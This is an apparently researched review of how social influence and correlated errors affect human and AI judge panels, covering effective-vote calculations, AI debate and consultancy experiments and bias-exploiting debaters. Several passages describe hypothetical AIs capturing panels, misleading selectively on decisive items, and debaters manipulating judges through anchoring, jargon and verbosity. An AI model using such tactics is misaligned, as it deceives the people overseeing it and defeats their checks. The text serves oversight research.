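Other researchers doubted the Zurich result that social influence does so little for accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls it surprising, because earlier work had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made estimates more accurate. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that the result depends on who sees whose answers.

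The experiment had 26 networks of 40 people each, plus eight control groups of 40 whose members saw no one else's answers. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. People in the networks answered once alone and then revised twice, each time after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to.

In 13 of the networks, everyone had four connections. The average error of these groups fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the first answers, with declines in 12 of the 13. In the control groups, it went from 0.69 to 0.68. The spread of answers shrank as it had in Zurich, but this time the group's average also moved toward the truth. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise less, so less accurate people moved toward them more than the reverse.

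In the remaining 13 networks, one person sat at the centre and everyone else saw only that person's answer. The group then moved towards that answer. If the central person's first answer lay on the same side of the group's average as the truth, the error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. If it lay on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central person could help even with an inaccurate answer. For example, if the truth is 100 and the group's average is 110, a central person who says 60 is much further off than the group but still pulls it in the right direction.

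Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls this kind of centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), who reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, conclude that the network is not enough to predict the result, which also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015) points out that a crowd that starts out biased may converge on its bias and then seem to agree on a value far from the truth.

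A panel of judges can therefore lose independence without losing accuracy. Control panels also have to exchange views as the other panels do, because estimates can converge even with no AI present. In the networks with four connections, the spread fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations after two rounds of seeing other people's estimates.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Yes-or-no verdicts need a different calculation. Score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose that every judge's score has the same variance, v, and that every pair of judges has the same correlation, r. The share of the n judges who are wrong on an item then has variance

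v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the judges were independent, r would be zero and the variance would be v/n. The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges, m, that would give the same variance as the real panel. Setting v/m equal to the expression above gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to 9/4.52, or 1.99, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent votes, m, can never exceed 1/r, which is 2.27 here. With a correlation of 0.1, nine judges would be equivalent to five independent votes.

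The effective number of votes describes how much the share of wrong verdicts varies. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how good the judges are and on how their errors cluster.

### Panels of AI judges

Researchers have measured these correlations most thoroughly in panels of AI judges. Developers often use such panels to grade other models' answers, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes.

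*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on four sets of 1,000 items. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, the model picks which of two explanations fits a short story better. The right answer in these three sets is the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. In RewardBench, the model picks the better of two AI answers, and the correct answers are fixed. Kohli estimated how accurate a majority vote would have been if each model had kept its own error rates but erred independently of the others.

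| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between predicted and actual accuracy, except for one unstable method that did better on RewardBench but worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.46. The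 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may share more or fewer errors.

Sampling one model several times gives even less independence. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries this way and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five. Predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by about eight percentage points when they assumed independence and by less than one when they included the correlation.

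Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. They treated each verdict as the result of a hidden score falling above or below a cutoff, and estimated the correlation between different models' hidden scores. This correlation averaged about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. It is not directly comparable with Kohli's much lower figures because the scales differ. For two judges who are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 between the errors themselves.

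Their model also gives the error rate that remains however many judges vote. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time and the hidden correlation is 0.6, a majority vote is always wrong at least about 14 per cent of the time. A single judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, so even an unlimited panel would remove less than a third of the errors.

Li and Hai estimate the correlation between judges separately for items that deserve approval and items that don't. If judges share more errors on the bad items, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a split vote. An AI that captured panels only when its work was bad would create this imbalance.

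Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested juries of three small models in *SLMJury* and found that voting added only 0.06 per cent to accuracy that was already near 89 per cent. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 97 per cent by majority vote, so these models probably shared most of their errors too.

The highest correlation between models from different companies comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation comes from the outcomes themselves, since two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if nobody could have done better. Spiro's figure for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from other research, so the comparison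 with models is only approximate.

None of these gaps measures harm done by influence. The models judged separately and nothing swayed them, so they had no earlier, independent accuracy to lose. The predicted accuracies are for a hypothetical ideal panel.

### One adviser for every judge

People who all consult the same AI could come to resemble these panels. Suppose nine people are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently. They then get an AI adviser that is also right 80 per cent of the time, and each judge has a 50 per cent chance of copying it on each item. Each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time, but their errors now have a correlation of 0.25, which is the chance that two judges both copy the AI. The nine judges are now equivalent to three independent votes, and the accuracy of their majority falls from 98 to 85 per cent.

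This happens because the judges' mistakes now fall on the same items. Each judge is right 90 per cent of the time when the AI is right, so the majority almost never fails, but only 40 per cent of the time when the AI is wrong, so the majority is usually wrong. No judge has become less accurate overall, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem. The AI can cause this without arguing or knowing that a panel exists.

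An experiment with real advice shows that this outcome isn't inevitable. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had 336 medical trainees, each working alone, diagnose lung cancer from 30 scans. An AI that was right on 25 of the scans helped some trainees only during the diagnosis, some only during earlier training, some at both stages and some at neither. The researchers then formed every possible committee of three within each group, took majority votes, and compared the accuracy of those votes with the accuracy expected if the members' errors had been independent.

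| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Shortfall from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| In training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| At both stages | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Sharing an adviser during diagnosis made the committees more accurate and brought them closer to independence. The trainees shared many errors before any AI was involved, and a more accurate adviser may have corrected some of them. The trainees also didn't copy the adviser blindly, as those who had help only during diagnosis went against it in 67 per cent of cases where it was wrong and 23 per cent where it was right.

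The difference between the first two rows is less certain than the reported p-values suggest. He and colleagues calculated those values by comparing thousands of simulated committees, but each group had only 84 people judging the same 30 scans. The AI was also meant to give accurate advice. An AI that misled selectively, like the trivia assistant described earlier, could give accurate advice on most items and wrong advice only on the ones that mattered.

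Spiro looked for shared influence outside the laboratory by examining 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved somewhat toward the AI models' predictions (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But those predictions were often right, so a crowd that was learning from events would also have moved toward them. Spiro therefore estimated movement toward the actual outcome and movement toward the AI forecast together. The movement toward the outcome was clear, but the movement toward the AI forecast was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.36).

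That result does not rule out influence, because the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and nobody recorded which forecasters had consulted an AI. The method is more useful for studying panels than the data were, because it separates people who follow an AI from people who reach the same answer through better evidence.

### Estimating the correlation from verdicts

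Estimating the correlation between judges' errors requires items with known answers and a record of which ones each judge got wrong. Suppose two judges each got 20 of 100 items wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about four items. If they were both wrong on ten, the correlation would be (0.10 − 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.80), or 0.375. Averaging this over all pairs of judges gives r for the formula. In Kohli's data, the effective number of votes stabilized after 200 to 300 items, so a dozen test questions would not be enough.

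It is safer to do this separately for good and bad items, as Li and Hai did. In a combined list, two lenient judges who approve some bad items but never reject a good one will seem to share errors, even if they err independently on the bad items. A judge who approves everything has no variation within the good items or within the bad ones, so the correlation is undefined for both.

To study influence, researchers should make the estimate twice, once from the independent ballots and once from the ballots cast after the AI's advice. A high correlation in the second set alone is weak evidence of influence, because hard items also make judges err together. The last column below describes nine people who never meet an AI or one another, and who are always right on half of the items and right 60 per cent of the time on the rest.

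| | Independent judges | Judges who copy an AI half the time | Judges with easy and hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each judge | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of votes | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy of the majority | 98% | 85% | 87% |
| Items with at least two judges on each side | 56% | 37% | 46% |

The last row uses a measure from Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. They calculate how often a panel of independent, equally skilled judges should split. With 20 judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two judges dissent on 61 per cent of items. A panel that splits less often than expected may have lost its independence. But Sasahara and colleagues note that easy items and unequal skill can also reduce splits,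 so only a shortfall that remains after allowing for both is evidence of dependence.

The items alone can produce correlation between human judges' labels. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, so no annotator could have influenced another in the calculation. The ten labels were still worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16.

For the AI judges, Kohli tried to control for difficulty by shuffling each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree. On MNLI, the shuffled errors had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.39 for the actual errors, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains little of the overlap. Difficulty in general may explain more, because some items may be hard for AI models but not for people.

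With a human panel and a known adviser, a more direct check is to compare the judges' accuracy on items the AI got right with their accuracy on items it got wrong. In the copying example, advised judges are right on 90 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, while control panels would be right on 80 per cent of both. If the AI's errors fell on hard items, control panels would do worse on those too, and the evidence of influence would be the extra drop in the advised panels' accuracy.

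A low correlation doesn't rule out capture either, because it averages over everything the panel judged. Suppose nine judges err independently on 20 per cent of items, and an AI persuades all nine to give the wrong verdict on one item in a hundred. The correlation between their errors rises only to about 0.04. The AI would still have succeeded if that one item was the decision it was trying to influence.

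## Panels that judged AI debates: accuracy before and after discussion

Experiments on debate between two AI systems often include a comparison called consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer while the judge questions it. Both setups are useful for studying capture because researchers usually assign each AI its answer and can check whether judges moved toward it.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate and consultancy on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the AI systems could read the story, but they could show the judges quotations that software had checked against the text. Debaters wrote their arguments for each round simultaneously, after seeing the earlier rounds. Consultants argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. Human judges, working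 individually, were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with consultancy and 60 per cent with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters increased the judges' accuracy, while more persuasive consultants reduced it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. All their judges were AI models. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it clearly beat having the judge answer without help only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When consultants could choose which answer to defend, judges believed them equally often whether they chose the right or the wrong one.

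### An experiment with three ballots

All of these judges worked alone. Carro and colleagues added panels and chose topics that few people know much about, such as exascale computers and mirror molecules. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements, each tied to a broader belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is unlikely to believe that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 played the consultant and both debaters, each with three turns of at most 100 words.

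The researchers first asked participants about the broader belief, aiming for equal numbers who had it right and wrong. This let them count both the people a debate corrected and the people it misled. Some groups were uneven, with 48 people right and 32 wrong in consultancy, and 77 right and 50 wrong in the discussion groups. Participants then chose between the two specific statements before and after reading a debate or questioning a consultant, and some voted a third time after a group chat. The paper reports 507 participants, but the samples in its results add up to 493.

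| Human judges | Sample | Right before | Right after the AI's arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, one judge | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, one judge | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
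| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains for single judges who read a debate and for both kinds of voting were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028 for all three). No other change in the table was significant.

The evidence that debate helps is probably stronger than that p-value suggests. The people who later joined a discussion had already read the same kind of debate and voted on it alone, so it makes sense to pool them with the single judges. Of the pooled 324 people, 58 went from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong. Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large less than once in a thousand tries.

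Consultancy changed more minds than debate did. Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 34 switched their answer, compared with 23 of the 92 single judges who read a debate. But 18 of the 34 switched to the wrong answer and 16 to the right one, so accuracy barely changed. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. In a rough comparison, debate's advantage over consultancy was 19 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2 to 36.

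### The ballot between debate and discussion

People in the human discussion groups were 10 points more accurate on their last ballot than on their first. The whole gain had appeared by the middle ballot, before anyone had talked. Without that ballot, a researcher might have credited the discussion. During the discussion, six people corrected a wrong answer and seven abandoned a right one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. With so few switches, the data cannot rule out that discussion raised or lowered accuracy by about six points.

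Even with three ballots, the study cannot show what would have happened without a debate, because no group voted twice with nothing in between or held a discussion without first reading a debate. The researchers also did not collect a joint verdict from the human discussion groups, so they could not measure deadlock or test a decision rule on people who had discussed the debate.

Discussion may have had little left to add in the debate experiment, because people had already read the arguments for both sides and had been told not to look anything up. Logic puzzles are different, because a member who has solved one can demonstrate the solution to the others. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 group chats in which people worked on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Average scores rose from 0.59 to 0.71 during the chats.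 Of the people who started with a wrong answer, 27 per cent finished with the right one, and 20 per cent of those who started right finished wrong.

In the groups with two AI judges, one started with the right belief and the other with the wrong one. The participants did not know what they were talking to. During the chat, nine of the 105 people moved to the right answer and six moved away from it. The two AI judges agreed in about a third of the groups both before and after the chat.

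### Votes by people who never met

Carro and colleagues formed the voting panels afterwards by grouping people who had read the same debate, and counted the votes they had cast before any discussion. The voting results reuse verdicts from people in other rows of the table, so they are not separate evidence that debate works. Carro and colleagues report only one set of 72 trios, and another grouping might give somewhat different figures.

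Much of the larger gain from voting arises because taking a majority amplifies the gain in individual accuracy. Across the 324 people from whom the researchers drew the trios, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. A majority of three independent judges is right about 48 per cent of the time if each has the lower accuracy, and about 63 per cent of the time if each has the higher. A 10-point gain for individuals therefore becomes a 15-point gain for panels. Likewise, an AI that lowered individual accuracy from 58.6 to 48.5 per cent would lower the panels' accuracy by about 15 points.

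Weighting votes by confidence made little difference. It gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 panels after the debate, compared with 45 for a plain majority, and it was already two panels ahead before the debate. Weighting helps only if confident judges are right more often, as they were in this experiment. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or above after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time. But consultancy, in which judges hear only one side, raised confidence without raising accuracy, and the researchers did not test weighted voting on those judges.

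### AI judges who gave way to the majority

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers told each judge to hold either the right or the wrong broader belief. In panels of three or seven, one belief always had one more judge than the other. Uniform panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew on five models from three companies, and the judges had different demographic profiles.

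Models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the vote, so the minority switching rate (the share of outvoted judges who change their verdict during discussion) should be compared with the rate among majority judges. In uniform panels of three, 25.1 per cent of outvoted judges switched, compared with 8.2 per cent of majority judges. When the instructions required a consensus, the figures were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

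Nobody was trying to sway the judges during these discussions, so the switching alone is not evidence of capture. But it suggests that if an AI won over a majority early, the judges themselves could do much of the remaining persuasion.

Human judges may behave differently. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that in Solomon Asch's 1951 conformity experiments, people went along with a unanimous wrong group on about 32 per cent of the critical trials. Asch's participants did not face a panel exchanging reasons, so that figure is only a loose guide. Tak and colleagues found that AI groups followed majorities more often than human groups did on the card puzzle. Carro and colleagues do not report a minority switching rate for people, but someone could calculate it from the data they released.

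In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of AI agents that gave in to their peers ranged from 8 per cent for one model to 90 per cent for another. The paper reports that agents that gave in could still represent their original premise internally, so a changed vote does not prove a changed belief. In people, a private ballot after the group decision would help to show whether they had changed their beliefs or only their votes, but the consensus panels did not hold one.

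### Accuracy lost under forced consensus

Free discussion barely changed the accuracy of uniform three-judge panels, which was 50.5 per cent before and 50.0 per cent after. Forced consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = 0.022). Nearly all of this loss came from panels in which most judges had started with the right belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent.

Conformity alone cannot explain the drop in accuracy that Carro and colleagues attribute to it. When an outvoted judge adopts the majority's answer, the panel reaches the decision its majority already favoured. Accuracy can fall only if the majority switches to the minority's answer or the panel fails to agree.

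Failure to agree may account for much of the drop in accuracy. The researchers scored a panel as wrong if it reached no agreement, which happened in about 16 of 386 panels (4.1 per cent). Only 19 fewer panels were right after discussion than before it. Among the panels that did agree, accuracy fell by less than one point if all 16 deadlocked panels had correct majorities beforehand, and by about five points if none did. Reporting deadlocks separately from wrong decisions would show how much of the drop they caused.

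Comparing consensus with voting also overstates how much discussion lowered accuracy. After discussion, consensus panels were almost 10 percentage points less accurate than panels that simply voted, which were right 53.8 per cent of the time. But the researchers ran the two sets of panels separately, and the consensus panels were already about five points less accurate before they began to talk.

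There is still no sign that these discussions helped uniform panels. Laddha and colleagues also let groups of small models discuss whether answers were correct, and no group that did so was more accurate than its strongest member working alone.

Requiring agreement also makes unanimity harder to interpret. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan considers courts and committees that a powerful outsider has forced to agree. Consensus then becomes a sign of capture, and Dewan argues that the best defence is a rule against convicting by consensus. The AI panels show that a decision rule can produce near-unanimity without an outsider. Control panels should therefore work under the same rule as the panels that meet the AI.

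### Right and wrong minorities

In uniform panels, outvoted judges seemed to give up right answers more readily than wrong ones, the opposite of what we would expect if good arguments decided the discussions.

| Panel | Outvoted judges with the right belief who abandoned the right answer | Outvoted judges with the wrong belief who adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
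| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The result for uniform panels is uncertain. For three judges, the difference between right and wrong minorities has a corrected p-value of 0.55, or 0.22 after adjusting for how confident each side was. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may have been more persuasive, or that judges may have held more firmly to the wrong belief they had been given. The difference could also be due to chance.

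The reversal is clearer in diverse panels, but only in those with seven judges (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.21 for three). Discussion also raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = 0.006). The gain for diverse three-judge panels, from 59.5 to 63.1 per cent, was not significant after correction. Adding judges made no significant difference to final accuracy in either kind of panel.

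Diversity itself may not have caused the improvement, because all the uniform panels used Claude Sonnet 4, while the diverse ones included models that may be more willing to drop an assigned belief. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was assigned a wrong belief and judged debates alone, its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. Testing uniform panels of each model would show whether the mixture matters or some models are just better judges. The demographic profiles would need a separate test, since only the diverse panels had them.

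### Two camps behind one average

A debate can divide judges without changing their overall accuracy. The gap between camps is the accuracy of judges who started with the right belief minus the accuracy of those who started with the wrong one. All the judges in this table worked alone. Each arrow points from the value before the AI's arguments to the value after them.

| Judges and protocol | Right belief, % correct | Wrong belief, % correct | Overall, % correct | Gap, points |
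|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4 → 99.5 | 16.7 → 5.6 | 51.5 → 52.5 | 70 → 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4 → 93.4 | 13.1 → 8.1 | 52.3 → 50.8 | 78 → 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0 → 100 | 3.5 → 20.2 | 50.3 → 60.1 | 93 → 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0 → 75.0 | 11.0 → 21.0 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 81 → 54 |
| People, debate | 61.7 → 70.2 | 20.0 → 44.4 | 41.3 → 57.6 | 42 → 26 |
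| People, consultancy | 60.4 → 58.3 | 37.5 → 34.4 | 51.3 → 48.8 | 23 → 24 |

The clearest case is GPT-5.2, whose overall accuracy rose by one point while the gap between its camps grew by 24 points. The changes in both camps were significant before correction for multiple tests (p < 0.001). When Claude judged debates alone, its changes were smaller and not significant. Debate also widened the gap between camps in all seven sets of AI panels, but only 4 of the 14 tests remained significant after correction.

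In the uniform three-judge panels with free discussion, judges with the right belief were correct 91.2 per cent of the time before the debate, 97.1 per cent after it and 84.7 per cent after discussion. The figures for judges with the wrong belief were 10.9, 3.9 and 15.3 per cent. If one judge comes from each group and their verdicts are otherwise independent, the chance that they disagree is 82 per cent before the debate, 93 per cent after it and 74 per cent after discussion. The debate therefore divided the judges further and discussion brought them closer together, but overall accuracy stayed near 50 per cent.

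A smaller gap between camps is not always an improvement. Consultancy narrowed the gap between Claude's two camps because judges in both became more willing to accept what the consultant told them. Accuracy rose 10 points among judges with the wrong belief and fell 17 points among those with the right belief.

The widening may also be partly due to how the AI judges got their beliefs. They were told to answer from an assigned perspective but could revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that sided more firmly with its assigned belief after a debate may have been following instructions rather than responding to the arguments. The human judges brought their own beliefs, and debate narrowed the gap between them, mainly by correcting those who had started out wrong. No change within either human camp was significant after statistical correction.

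### Opposed beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited people whose beliefs conflicted much more strongly. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19. The other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Participants worked alone and judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions with GPT-4o.

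Debate raised accuracy from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent in the mainstream camp and from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent in the sceptical camp, so the gap between them stayed at about two points. Under consultancy, overall accuracy barely changed, going from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, but the mainstream camp went from four points ahead of the sceptical camp to eight points behind.

Splitting the consultancy sessions by whether the consultant was right reveals a much larger effect.

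| Accuracy in consultancy | Consultant argued for the right answer | Consultant argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 63% → 86% | 64% → 29% |
| Sceptical judges | 61% → 82% | 58% → 47% |
| All judges | 62% → 84% | 61% → 37% |

The share of verdicts that matched the consultant's answer rose 23 points, from 50 to 73 per cent. This pull towards the consultant's answer does not show up in overall accuracy because the consultants argued for the truth about half the time. The gap between the two camps reversed because, although both became more accurate when the consultant was right, the mainstream judges' accuracy fell far more when the consultant was wrong.

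The difference between the camps is less certain than the pull, because a test of whether the effect of prior beliefs differed between debate and consultancy gave p = 0.13. Comparisons between the two protocols are also somewhat biased towards debate, because the 51 people who judged debates had already taken part in consultancy, and the researchers chose them for their thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning.

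Two camps can be equally accurate and still disagree. Suppose one camp is right about only the first five of ten claims and the other is right about only the last five. Both are 50 per cent accurate, so the gap in accuracy is zero, but they disagree about every claim. This could not happen in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, where the right broader belief always pointed to the right specific answer. It can happen with claims about COVID-19, because sceptical views sometimes point to the right answer and sometimes to the wrong one. To find out whether debate brought those camps closer to agreement, researchers would have to compare the share of each camp that called each claim true, before and after the debate.

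## Detective debates: measuring the pull toward the manipulated side

Overall accuracy hid most of what the COVID-19 consultants did to their judges, and any test for manipulation that counts wrong answers has the same weakness. An AI that manipulates people toward a true answer makes them more accurate, so the manipulation looks like help in an accuracy score. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it leads to a bad outcome, and measures manipulation and outcomes separately.

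The gains and losses in accuracy can nearly cancel out. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested people on a ten-question quiz and paid them for right answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random, and for the wrong answer on the rest. People working alone were right 70.2 per cent of the time. Those who chatted with the AI were right 82.4 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Those two figures average about 69 per cent, so the AI's effect would hardly show in overall accuracy.

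The researchers also counted how often people chose the answer the AI was arguing for. That answer was chosen at random, so someone who ignored the AI would match it about half the time, however much they knew. People matched it 67.5 per cent of the time, a directional pull of 17.5 points. The 50 per cent baseline applies only when questions where the AI argued for the right answer are combined with those where it argued for the wrong one. When the AI argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 45.7 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for people working alone.

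Debate should offer more protection than a chat with one persuader, because an opponent can answer back. But *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate. If most judges share a weakness, a debater can win by exploiting it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people who judged AI-written debates about detective stories.

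### Manipulating either side

The researchers used four mysteries with known culprits, about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and trophy. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had suspected most. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read only the debate, not the story.

Each story had one unmanipulated debate. To make the other versions, the researchers had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four human weaknesses:

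- anchoring, or relying too heavily on early information
- fallacy oversight, or missing faulty logic
- pro-jargon bias, or trusting technical language
- verbosity bias, or preferring longer arguments

They did this to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, with two versions each time. That gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

The 369 people in the analysis each judged one debate and earned a bonus for identifying the culprit.

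| Debate | Judges | Right |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 72 | 51% |
| True side manipulated | about 150 | 60% |
| False side manipulated | about 150 | 43% |
| All manipulated debates | 297 | 52% |

The two middle rows are estimates from the paper's published counts. Of the 297 people who judged manipulated debates, 153 were right and 174 chose the manipulated side. Manipulation raised accuracy by about nine points or lowered it by about eight, depending on which side used it. Overall accuracy was practically the same with or without manipulation.

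### The signed predictor

To measure the pull directly, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues ignored who was guilty. They called the debater who spoke first side A and the other side B. Y is 1 if a judge chose side A and 0 otherwise. X is +1 if side A used the manipulation, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. They then fitted a logistic model,

logit P(Y = 1) = α + βX

where the logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant α captures any general preference for side A, and β captures the effect of the manipulation. If manipulation made no difference, β would be zero.

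The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. Converted back to probabilities, they imply that 69.3 per cent of judges choose side A when it uses the manipulation and 52.0 per cent when side B does. The directional pull is half of that difference,

Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)]

where σ reverses the logit. Halving is necessary because the difference includes a push toward A in one condition and a push toward B in the other. The result is 8.6 percentage points toward the manipulated side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002).

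This model fits the unmanipulated debates poorly. It predicts that 61.0 per cent of their judges would choose side A, but 70.8 per cent did. Side A got 66.9 per cent when it used the manipulation and 49.7 per cent when side B did. Compared with the unmanipulated debates, manipulation did not help side A and gained side B 21 points. With only 72 judges, the 70.8 per cent could be off by about 10 points either way, and the mismatch has a borderline p-value of about 0.05, calculated from the published counts. The experiment is good evidence of the 17-point difference between the two manipulated conditions, but the model assumes that this difference divides evenly into 8.6 points each way.

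### How far the figure applies

None of the four manipulations had a statistically significant effect alone.

| Manipulation | Judges | Pull, points | 95% interval | Named the manipulated side | Also named the kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 32% | 8% |
| Fallacy oversight | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 24% | 8% |
| Pro-jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 28% | 8% |
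| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 35% | 21% |

All four estimates are in the same direction, and the differences between them are well within what chance would produce (p = 0.96). The verbose versions also included an extra supporting reason, so some of their pull may come from ordinary persuasion.

The researchers had also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. Six AI models judged every candidate, and the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. No human verdict influenced the selection, so it doesn't explain away the human result. But the 8.6 points come from manipulation that had already moved at least one AI judge, and ordinary debates may contain much weaker rhetoric.

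The researchers chose the final debates using the AI models' own verdicts, so the models' results on those debates aren't evidence that AI judges are easier to manipulate than humans. The models were right 78 per cent of the time when the true side used the manipulation and 28 per cent when the false side did. Half the difference is 25 points, nearly three times the human figure.

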